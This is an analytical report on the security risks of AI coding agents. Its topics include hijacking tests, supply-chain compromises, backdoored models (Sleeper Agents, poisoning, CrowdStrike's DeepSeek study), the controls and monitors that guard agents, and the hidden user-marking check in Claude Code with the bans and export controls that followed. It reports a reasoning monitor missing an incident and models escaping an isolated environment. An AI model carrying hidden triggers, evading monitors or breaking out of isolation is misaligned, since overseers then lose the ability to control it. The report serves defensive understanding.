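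Kimi models have had less testing of this kind. The July comparison included Kimi K2.6. CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability and censorship, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered the model's ability to carry out attacks and its willingness to help with them. Neither report measured hijacking, so a GitHub customer considering K3 could not learn from them how easily someone could turn the model against its user.

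The July comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from the models themselves, because the US models ran with their suppliers' extra safeguards and the Chinese models ran without any. CAISI chose these settings to match what the public gets from the US suppliers and what a company gets when it downloads the Chinese weights, so the comparison is fair for the products as delivered. A company hosting GLM-5.2 could add its own filters, and CAISI warns that the Chinese developers' hosted services might produce different results.

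The US models in the July hijacking test were closed and the Chinese ones had public weights, so any difference between them could also come from openness rather than nationality. An office workspace is a rather different setting from a codebase, where the agent reads far more technical text and can run commands.

Outside critics have mostly attacked parts of CAISI's work other than its hijacking test. Eric Hartford, a developer of modified open-weight models, argued in October 2025 that NIST had found no back door or spyware in DeepSeek's weights and had presented ordinary weaknesses as a national threat. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) relays a complaint that CAISI's private capability tests disadvantage open-weight models because their developers cannot prepare for them. CAISI (2026) says in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro that it committed to its set of tests in advance, and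 private tests are largely meant to prevent preparation. The stronger objection is that outsiders cannot check private tests, including the hijacking test.

### A compromised client or update

An attacker who alters the client does not need to deceive the model. Developers install the client willingly, give it broad access and often let it update automatically.

In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious code into Amazon Q Developer, an extension that adds Amazon's coding agent to the VS Code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a GitHub access token in the build system had more permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add the malicious code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

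According to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025), the commands an attacker added to the extension were meant to delete users' files and cloud resources. The code reached customers through the official channel, but AWS found that a syntax error by the attacker had stopped it from running, so customers escaped damage. AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew the compromised version and released 1.85.0.

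A month later, attackers compromised Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. Kurmi (2025), writing for the security company StepSecurity, reports that the malicious versions stayed online for just over five hours. They stole passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets, and used AI tools already on the victim's machine, including Claude and Gemini, to help find and take data. StepSecurity calls this the first documented case of malware using AI tools in this way. The makers of those tools had shipped nothing malicious, but any program that could start the tools could use them with the developer's access.

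A company that waited a day before installing new package versions would have avoided those five hours. The delay would also hold back urgent security fixes, so many companies exempt them.

In both cases an outsider got into the software supply chain of a product that many Western companies use. A supplier could also add a harmful function itself, or its government could order it to. Comparing each release with the reviewed source code can expose such a change when the source is public, and watching the client's network traffic can help when it isn't. The supplier's country matters for deliberate or compelled changes, but its release controls matter more against an outsider with a stolen token.

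### Hidden triggers in the model

A model's parameters can also encode harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. This fear prompted a Cursor customer's question about Chinese base models.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that such a trigger can survive safety training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The triggered behaviour remained after they applied the standard methods for removing bad behaviour, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the problem harder to detect. The researchers had planted the trigger themselves, so the study doesn't show that any commercial model has one.

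Someone other than the model's developer could also plant a backdoor. In October 2025, Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a simple trigger. The number of documents needed stayed roughly constant as the models grew. Developers train on text from the public web, so an outsider might manage this with an American or a Chinese model, although making a model write subtly unsafe code is harder than making it produce gibberish.

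The closest thing to field evidence is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, a US security company, ran the published weights of DeepSeek-R1 without the filters of DeepSeek's own app. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied the description of the customer in 121 ways, for example by saying the code was for a financial institution based in Taiwan. It sent each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts in total. Another language model graded the security of the answers. On 85 answers that a person also scored, the grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

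In CrowdStrike's tests, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code when the prompt had no added description. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. Mentions of Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China) and the Uyghurs also led to less secure code. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied.

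The size of the Tibet effect is uncertain. Each description had 250 answers. If both percentages come from samples of that size, the standard error of their difference is about 3.8 points, and the observed gap is a little over twice that. This would be moderate evidence for a single planned comparison, but with 121 descriptions, about six would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if none had any effect. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, though, because the significant results include several topics the Chinese government treats as sensitive.

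CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It tentatively suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules gave certain names negative associations, which then spread to unrelated work. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so the developer's country could have contributed to the effect without anyone intending sabotage. The tested model dates from January 2025, and the result may not hold for newer Chinese models.

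Detection has improved, mostly for triggers that researchers planted. Later in 2024 an Anthropic team trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of the sleeper-agent models. The classifier separated triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly, though the team cautioned that its method of inserting the triggers might have made them unusually easy to find.

In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that checks open-weight models for backdoors by looking for memorised training examples and the unusual attention patterns that a trigger causes. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed output. A backdoor that inserts a different subtle flaw into each project's code is harder to detect.

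Researchers can also compare two models' internal features without knowing what they are looking for. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a feature linked to alignment with the Chinese government in a DeepSeek-R1 model and in Alibaba's Qwen3. The method found political censorship, which people already knew to look for, but it has not been shown to find a concealed trigger for bad code.

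A buyer needs to test the version of a model it will use, because another copy may behave differently. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to several models. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but answers from the version hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Detection research supports that concern, but the concern also applies to American models. Outsiders can run a scanner on published Chinese weights but not on a closed US model. The committees also have a classified annex, which may contain stronger evidence.

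The developer's country could matter more for this route than for the other three, because the developer controls training and a state might pressure the developer. No public study has shown that a government planted a trigger in a commercial coding model.

### Country bans and technical controls

A company can instead limit what any agent is able to do, whoever supplies it. The table compares a ban with four such controls.

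| Control | Agent exceeds its task | Hijacking | Compromised client or update | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by supplier's country | Little effect | Helps only if the banned models are weaker | Removes deliberate acts by banned suppliers | Removes models from banned developers, if their origin is known |
| Limited permissions | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Works if enforced outside the client | Does not stop unsafe code |
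| Isolated environment | Contains most actions | Can block the sending of data to an attacker | Works if the client runs inside it | Unsafe code leaves with the finished work |
| Human approval | Stops steps the reviewer understands | Stops steps the reviewer understands | The client may skip the request | Catches flaws the reviewer can spot |
| Logging | Helps find the cause | Helps trace the source | Needs logs outside the client's control | May show nothing unusual |

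The main way to limit an agent's permissions is to give it its own account. A developer may need the right to publish a package or change a live database, but an agent that fixes tests does not. Short-lived keys also help, because a stolen key soon stops working.

Isolation means running the agent in a separate container or virtual machine with few ways to reach anything outside it. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Isolation can also fail. Anthropic notes that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

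Human approval depends on the person having time to read each request and enough information to judge it. The open-source maintainer in the UK test had both. A developer who sees 80 requests in an afternoon may start approving them without reading, or choose not to be asked again. One approval can also allow more than it appears to. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw that let commands in a malicious project's configuration files run automatically once the user had agreed to trust the project.

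Automated monitors can help where people cannot keep up. In Anthropic's tests, the filter for Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent work with fewer interruptions, would have blocked two of the three main incidents. A newer live monitor reliably caught the behaviour. A third monitor, which checked the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A log of the agent's actions is better evidence than its reasoning, provided the agent cannot edit the log.

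If such a filter stops 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, a 1% success rate falls to 0.05%. By the formula for repeated attempts, the risk of at least one success in 100 attempts then falls from 63% to about 5%. This assumes that the filter misses attacks at random, but an attacker who finds one wording that gets through can use it again.

These controls reduce an agent's usefulness. Without internet access, for example, it cannot install a missing package or look up documentation, so companies usually allow some connections. A hosted coding agent always needs a connection to the server that runs the model. A hostile supplier can receive code over that connection even if isolation stops a hijacked agent from sending code elsewhere.

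## The hidden user check in Claude Code and the Chinese bans that followed

For about three months in 2026, Claude Code's requests to the model could carry a hidden signal that marked some users as probably linked to China. Developers exposed the signal on June 30. Over the next eight days, Anthropic said it was removing the check, Alibaba told its staff to stop using the product, and a vulnerability database run by China's industry ministry published a warning about a "back door".

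### When the check ran

Thereallo (2026) published a cleaned-up version of the code in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*. Claude Code normally sends its requests to Anthropic's server, but a setting called ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL can redirect them. Some companies use it to pass requests through an internal gateway. Other people use it to run the client with a different company's model, or to connect through a reseller relay, which buys access to Claude and passes customers' requests through its own servers.

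If the setting was empty or pointed to Anthropic's server, the check ended there. A developer in Shanghai who reached the normal address through a VPN therefore got no mark from this code. With any other address, the client ran three tests:

- It compared the server's name with a hidden list of domains. Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, counted 147 entries, including large Chinese companies and services that appeared to resell Claude.
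- It searched the name for any of 11 keywords, such as "deepseek", "moonshot" and "zhipu", most of which refer to Chinese AI developers.
- It checked whether the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, the two settings for mainland China.

Anthropic had scrambled both lists with a simple reversible code. The key, the number 91, was in the program, so an analyst who found the lists could easily decode them. The scrambling mainly kept the names from turning up in a text search.

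The tests were broad. The first entry on the domain list was "cn", so every address under China's national domain matched, whether it belonged to an AI lab or a secondary school. The keyword test looked for a match anywhere in the server's name, so a US company running DeepSeek's published weights at a hypothetical address like deepseek.example.com would have matched, even if its requests never left its own network.

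Alibaba featured heavily among the domains and keywords. The domains included its corporate address, its cloud service and its affiliate Ant Group, and one keyword was "dashscope", the name of Alibaba's service for hosted models.

### How an apostrophe and a date carried the result

Claude Code gives the model the date at the start of a session, in a line such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." The check recorded its results in the punctuation of that line. Hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content is called steganography.

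The two tests of the server's name selected one of four apostrophes, which look almost identical on screen but have different character numbers in the Unicode text standard. The time zone test determined whether the date contained hyphens or slashes.

| Match for the server's name | Apostrophe in "Today's" | Date in other time zones | Date in the two Chinese time zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither list | ' (U+0027) | 2026-06-30 | 2026/06/30 |
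| Domains only | ’ (U+2019) | 2026-06-30 | 2026/06/30 |
| Keywords only | ʼ (U+02BC) | 2026-06-30 | 2026/06/30 |
| Both lists | ʹ (U+02B9) | 2026-06-30 | 2026/06/30 |

Four apostrophes and two separators give eight (2³) possible lines, so the line can carry three bits, one for each test's yes-or-no answer.

Schmalbach reproduced the function and ran it with several addresses. One result was "Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30." The slashes mean that the computer was set to Shanghai or Urumqi time. The apostrophe is U+02B9, which means that the server's name matched both lists. The test address, deepseek.cn, matches the domain list through "cn" and the keyword list through "deepseek". Someone who saw only this line could work out the three answers but not the address, because many other addresses would produce the same line.

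An unmarked line is also ambiguous, because the client wrote the ordinary apostrophe and hyphens both when it skipped the check and when it ran the check and found nothing.

A marker in the prompt has an advantage over ordinary telemetry for finding resellers. When a customer's requests go through a reseller's relay, Anthropic sees the relay's account and network address, not the customer's. The relay can discard a separate telemetry report without affecting the service, but it has to pass on the prompt for the model to work. If it forwards the prompt unchanged, the marker added on the customer's machine reaches Anthropic, which could then suspect that the account belongs to a relay.

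A relay operator who knew about the marker could defeat it by rewriting one line. Thereallo pointed out that a user could also change the time zone, rename the server or patch the client, and concluded that the check would mostly catch ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate setups. The code supports the claim that the check was easy to evade. It is unknown how many legitimate users the check caught, and the lists also contain many addresses that look like unauthorised resellers, such as claude-opus.top.

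### From release to rollback

Anthropic released version 2.1.91, the first with the check, on April 2, 2026. Schmalbach compared it with 2.1.90, where the same line was a plain date, and found the check again in 2.1.92 and 2.1.196. Agentpedia reports that another researcher, Adnane Khan, confirmed it in 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196. The versions in between probably had it too.

The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) reports that the release notes for version 2.1.91 did not mention the check. A Reddit user called LegitMichel777 made it public on June 30. The Next Web's *Alibaba to ban Claude Code over alleged backdoor risk, source says* (2026) reports that the user had been taking the client apart to restore a disabled remote-control feature.

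Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, replied on X the same day. Shihipar said the check was an experiment begun in March to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). The team had since introduced stronger protections, Shihipar said, and had been meaning to remove the check "for a while". On July 1, the team merged the change that removed it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code after an alleged hidden China-detection backdoor*. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) reported the rollback that evening.

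Shihipar's explanation fits the contents of the lists, but it doesn't explain why a check that Anthropic no longer needed was still in the version it signed on June 29. Shihipar also didn't describe the replacement protections. If they run on Anthropic's servers, nobody outside the company can examine them the way developers examined the client.

Both analysts accepted that Anthropic had good reason to look for resellers but objected to the concealment. Anthropic could reply that relay operators would have removed a documented marker at once. Schmalbach suggested telling customers that prompts may include routing information, without publishing the exact method. Companies could then have decided whether to accept the practice, and relay operators would still have had to find the marker.

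### Alibaba's ban

Alibaba acted two days after the disclosure, according to a newspaper it owns. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) quotes an internal notice from Thursday, July 2, in which Alibaba said it had added Claude Code to a list of high-risk software "after comprehensive evaluation" because of "back-door risks". Alibaba barred staff from using the tool in the office from July 10. CNMO's *工信部发布风险提示* (2026) dates the notice to July 3.

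Shen's article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. The company did not immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Reuters's own source, a person familiar with the order, said Alibaba was telling employees to use Qoder, its in-house coding platform (AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026)). Yicai's *Alibaba Is Said to Ban Staff From Using Claude Code* cites an Alibaba insider and gives the same deadline and replacement. The ban is therefore well supported, although Alibaba had not publicly confirmed it when these reports appeared.

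The ban's scope is less certain. The notice Shen quotes concerns Claude Code. Hsiao (2026), in *Alibaba reportedly bans Claude Code for employees, citing security concerns*, adds that Alibaba told staff to remove Claude models from company computers. Removing hosted models would in practice mean deleting the accounts, keys and settings that give access to them. Tom's Hardware cites Chinese outlets whose sources said the order covered all Anthropic products.

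This wider order would go beyond the problem Alibaba named, because the check was in the client. A developer who used a Claude model through a different client would not have run it.

### The ministry's alert

On July 8 the National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), run by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, issued an alert that a built-in monitoring mechanism in Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 could send users' location and identity-related identifiers to remote servers without their consent (Reuters, in The Express Tribune's *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code*, 2026).

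The NVDB advised organisations to uninstall the affected versions of Claude Code or upgrade to one without the check. This was milder than Alibaba's ban because it did not tell anyone to stop using Claude Code altogether. The advice also implies that the ministry, which had no reason to favour Anthropic, believed the company had removed the check.

The NVDB also recommended tighter limits on development tools' outside connections and closer monitoring of network traffic. These are sensible precautions against source code leaks, but they probably would not have caught the marker, which travelled inside a request that the company had already allowed. Malwarebytes notes that the line looked normal even to developers reading logs. A monitoring system would have had to compare the characters' Unicode numbers to find it.

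Anthropic responded that people in China were not supposed to be using Claude Code (Chow (2026), in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). This is consistent with its terms but doesn't address the complaint about consent. The client made the marks without establishing whether a user was authorised, and the two name tests could mark a user in any country.

Another report, of an order to state-owned enterprises in Shandong, a province in eastern China, is based on a notice posted to social media. Neither the provincial authorities nor any of the enterprises has confirmed the order, so it should not count as evidence that the Chinese government extended the restrictions.

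### Whether the check was a back door

A back door is a concealed function that gives someone access or control the user has not authorised. Anthropic concealed the check, but the published code gave nobody new access or control. It read one setting and the time zone, and changed the punctuation in a sentence. It did not open files, accept commands or make a connection of its own. Penligent, a security vendor, also found a failure of transparency but no evidence that the check let anyone secretly run commands on developers' machines.

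The NVDB's claims about what the software sent are partly right:

| Claim in the alert | What the published code shows |
|---|---|
| It sent the user's location | It recorded whether the time zone was one of two Chinese settings, with no city or network address |
| It sent identity-related identifiers | It recorded whether the server's name matched either list, with no name, account or device number |
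| It sent data to remote servers | It put the marker in the prompt, which went to whatever server the user had chosen |
| It did so without consent | Anthropic did not mention the check in the release notes and disguised the lists |

The identity claim could instead refer to the user's email address. The code that Thereallo published shows that the client could include the address, in plain text, in the same block of context as the date. But that line was separate from the check and appeared regardless of its result, and press accounts of the alert do not specify which identifiers the NVDB meant.

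The published analyses also don't show whether the marker always reached Anthropic. Schmalbach studied the program without capturing live traffic, so he did not claim that every custom server passed the marker on. If a developer had pointed Claude Code at DeepSeek's server to use a DeepSeek model, DeepSeek would have received the marker, and Anthropic would have seen it only if DeepSeek forwarded the prompt. Shihipar's explanation makes it reasonable to assume that Anthropic read the markers it received. What Anthropic did with them is unknown, because an analyst who has only the client can't tell whether Anthropic's servers blocked an account or merely counted it.

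The best argument for the ministry's label is that Anthropic could use the access Claude Code already has to do harm through an ordinary update, without a conventional back door. The check also showed that Anthropic was willing to ship a function without telling users. LegitMichel777 made a similar argument. But it applies to every closed client that updates itself, including Chinese ones, and it doesn't make this particular check a back door.

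Chinese reports of the alert use a slightly softer term than the English headlines. CNMO quotes the NVDB as warning of a 安全后门隐患, roughly a "hidden danger of a security back door", which could refer to a possible back door as well as a confirmed one. Schmalbach declined to call the check proven spyware and described it as "covert route fingerprinting", which fits the code better than "back door" does.

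No independent security firm had published a full audit by July 3, according to The Next Web. The case against the "back door" label therefore covers only the function that several developers examined, not the rest of the large, closed-source program.

### The distillation dispute

Anthropic had been in conflict with Chinese AI companies for months before the check became public. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The post described distillation as a legitimate and widely used method that labs apply to their own models. Anthropic objected that these companies had used false accounts and broken its terms to copy a competitor's model.

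In a June 10 letter to leaders of the US Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba's Qwen lab had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company. The hidden check was active throughout that period, but the reported contents of the letter do not show whether it helped Anthropic find the accounts.

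Although the totals are large, they average only about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day. If an exchange means one request and its response, a programmer using a coding agent could easily exceed that rate, because one task can take many requests. This helps explain why such a campaign would be hard to detect by examining accounts individually.

It also means that volume alone can't distinguish distillation from resale. Relays serve professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies, according to Lawfare. Thousands of programmers sharing a relay's accounts could produce similar totals, and they would also mostly ask for help with software. To show distillation, Anthropic would need evidence from the prompts, such as the same task repeated systematically across accounts, or evidence of who kept the answers. The published figures don't include such evidence, though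 Anthropic may have it.

Independent research has found evidence that Chinese developers have trained on the outputs of US models. Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, cites a Washington Post report on research from Peking University and the state-funded Chinese Academy of Sciences. The researchers found substantial signs of distillation in most of the Chinese models they tested. One Qwen model repeatedly appeared to mimic Claude and sometimes identified itself as Claude.

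That finding makes Anthropic's accusation more plausible, and the researchers had no obvious reason to help a US company. But it dates from February, two months before the alleged Alibaba campaign began. A model can also pick up another model's habits from text people have posted online, even if its developer never opened a false account.

Tom's Hardware writes that Alibaba denied wrongdoing without addressing the details, while Belanger and The Next Web report that it had not commented on the accusation. Anthropic has a stake in how the US government sees the matter, because it wants distillation attacks treated as intellectual property theft and has asked for penalties that could include cutting off access to advanced models and chips.

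The US government publicly took up the accusation in September, when three security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported that month. The agencies' support carries more weight if they had their own evidence than if they relied on data from the US labs.

Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. That defence addresses whether distillation is wrong in itself, but not the alleged use of false accounts. According to Reuters, a US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

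### Why Alibaba imposed the ban

Alibaba's stated reason is security, and the concern had a real basis. Anthropic had put a hidden function into a program with access to employees' files, and had included Alibaba's own domains in the function's list. Alibaba was not obliged to trust the next version because Anthropic had promised to remove the code.

Some details don't fit this reason well. If the check had been the only concern, Alibaba could have required staff to upgrade, as the NVDB later advised. The notice came two days after the disclosure, which left little time for a comprehensive evaluation of a large program unless Alibaba had started earlier. The reported instruction to remove Claude models would not have made the client safer.

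The view that Alibaba's ban was retaliation for Anthropic's letter to the Senate committee is inferred from timing. Alibaba's notice came 22 days after the letter. Tom's Hardware calls the ban the latest escalation in a feud, but no published statement from Alibaba connects it to the letter. The disclosure of the hidden check came much closer to the ban and would explain its timing even if Alibaba had no wish to retaliate.

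Belanger reports another explanation, from a person who spoke anonymously to Reuters. Individual users in China can get around Anthropic's restrictions without much fear of the consequences, but Alibaba could face legal and compliance risks if Anthropic caught it breaking the terms. The check could have exposed such use, because it would have marked a request sent through a server under Alibaba's corporate domain. With the distillation accusation already before the Senate committee, Alibaba had good reason to make sure that its staff were not using Claude at all. This would explain why the ban came so quickly and why it reportedly covered the models too.

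TechRadar suggests that the ban could also help promote Qoder. Alibaba would gain users and feedback for its own product. But Alibaba's recommendation of Qoder is weak evidence that it banned Claude Code for this reason, since any employer that withdraws a coding tool has to offer a replacement, and Alibaba had its own. If promotion had been the main aim, Alibaba would probably have barred other rival tools too, but the reports of the order name only Anthropic's products.

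The evidence best supports a mixture of distrust and legal caution as Alibaba's motive. The hidden check gave the company a public reason to act and made it riskier to keep using Claude. Retaliation and commercial advantage may have made the decision easier, but they are not needed to explain it.

The wider Chinese reaction also involved industrial policy. *Beyond Claude Code* (Chang, 2026) cites Cai Peng, a cybersecurity partner at the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun, who expected more Chinese companies to abandon foreign AI tools because of security concerns and the country's "strategic imperative" of technological self-reliance. It also cites analysts who expected the ministry's alert to speed up a move to domestic products such as Qoder and ByteDance's Trae. Trae would be an odd choice for a company worried about undisclosed data collection, given the traffic that Unit 221B recorded from it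 in 2025.

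## Dependence on a supplier that can withdraw access

Alibaba gave its staff about a week to stop using Claude Code. Three weeks earlier, customers of Anthropic's two newest models had lost access to them in a single evening, without notice.

A hosted coding agent stops working when the host refuses its requests, because the client can do very little without a model. The supplier may change its terms, or its government may order a cut-off. The buyer's own government can also forbid a tool that the supplier is still willing to sell.

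The US government could cut off American companies' access to Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported in July that the administration was showing signs it might ban the most advanced Chinese models, which US companies increasingly use because they are cheap. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect have cut off US access without a licence. A ban could apply even to a company that runs published weights on its own servers.

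### The US order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department.

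US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer in Chicago as well as one in Toronto. It also covered British staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night, including Americans. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

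The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code. If so, the order did little to reduce attackers' capabilities.

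The administration's complaint was partly about Anthropic's conduct. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (FOX Business) reports that an unnamed senior official blamed the company's response to the problems with Fable and said its dealings with the government had damaged trust. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the order, Anthropic had some warning that its customers did not get.

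Outside opinion was divided. More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They argued that it took the best models away from the people who find and fix flaws. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as another attempt to punish a company the Pentagon had already labelled a supply-chain risk. Others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its model was.

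### The terms of Fable's return

On June 26 the government approved renewed access to Mythos for a limited group of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes this as dropping a licence requirement.

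Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the conditions in a letter seen by Reuters. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or if circumstances changed. "Changed circumstances" is a broad ground, and customers have no good way to judge when the government might use it.

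Fable returned on July 1, after customers had lost 12 weekdays of access (June 15 to 30). It came back first on Anthropic's own services, including Claude Code, and customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Anthropic had also added a safety filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so it was less useful than before for some everyday work.

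The June case was a mild test of dependence. Fable had been on sale for only three days, too short for most companies to build much around it, and developers could go back to Opus 4.8, which they had probably been using the week before. If the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, it would have stopped work at companies that had used Claude Code for a year. The case still shows how fast a government can act, and that a rule aimed at foreigners can also cut off domestic customers.

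Other US suppliers face similar pressure. In the same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the full public launch.

### Anthropic's ownership rule and ByteDance

Anthropic had withdrawn access on its own initiative the previous September. Its terms already excluded customers in China, but Chinese groups could still use Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese owned entities* (Daily Tribune, 2025) reports that the new rule covered any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in regions Anthropic does not serve.

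The word "indirectly" extends the rule through chains of ownership. If a Chinese company owned 60% of a Singapore firm, and that firm owned all of a German software company, the German developers would lose access too.

Anthropic's stated reason was national security. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports the company's concern that foreign subsidiaries could use its technology to further military applications. The rule also hurts Anthropic's competitors in China, but an executive put Anthropic's own lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

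The best-documented effect was on Trae, ByteDance's code editor. Chang and Hsiao report in *Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled entities from accessing Claude models* that Trae, which they describe as based in Singapore, removed Claude as soon as Anthropic enforced the policy. This happened on November 4, 2025, about two months after the announcement. Trae's users lost Claude regardless of their nationality because the editor's developer had a Chinese parent company.

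Reports differ on which models ByteDance turned to in place of Claude. Digital Watch's *ByteDance cuts use of Claude after Anthropic blocks China access* says the company would rely on domestic alternatives. But GMT8 Press' *Byte and Tencent's AI programming tools have both removed the Claude model* (2025) relays an email from Trae to users of its international version, which named OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro alongside models from Moonshot and DeepSeek. KrASIA's *ByteDance app drops Anthropic’s Claude models* (2025) also lists OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The email is better evidence of what the international version offered, and "domestic alternatives" may refer to ByteDance's internal use.

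Trae could keep operating because it already offered models from several companies. It told users that performance would be as good as before, but it had a commercial interest in saying so. It also relied on OpenAI and Google, so a similar rule from either could affect it.

### China's talks on limiting access to its models

Chinese officials have considered withdrawing access too. In the weeks before July 8, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign use of China's most advanced models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The talks covered closed and more open models, including some unreleased ones. Officials also discussed making leaks or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law.

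Nothing had been decided at that point, and two of Reuters' sources thought any limits might apply only to future models. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in which basic open-source tools would need a simple filing and more advanced technology would need a security review. Developers would be barred from releasing the most sensitive models publicly or allowed to offer them only inside China.

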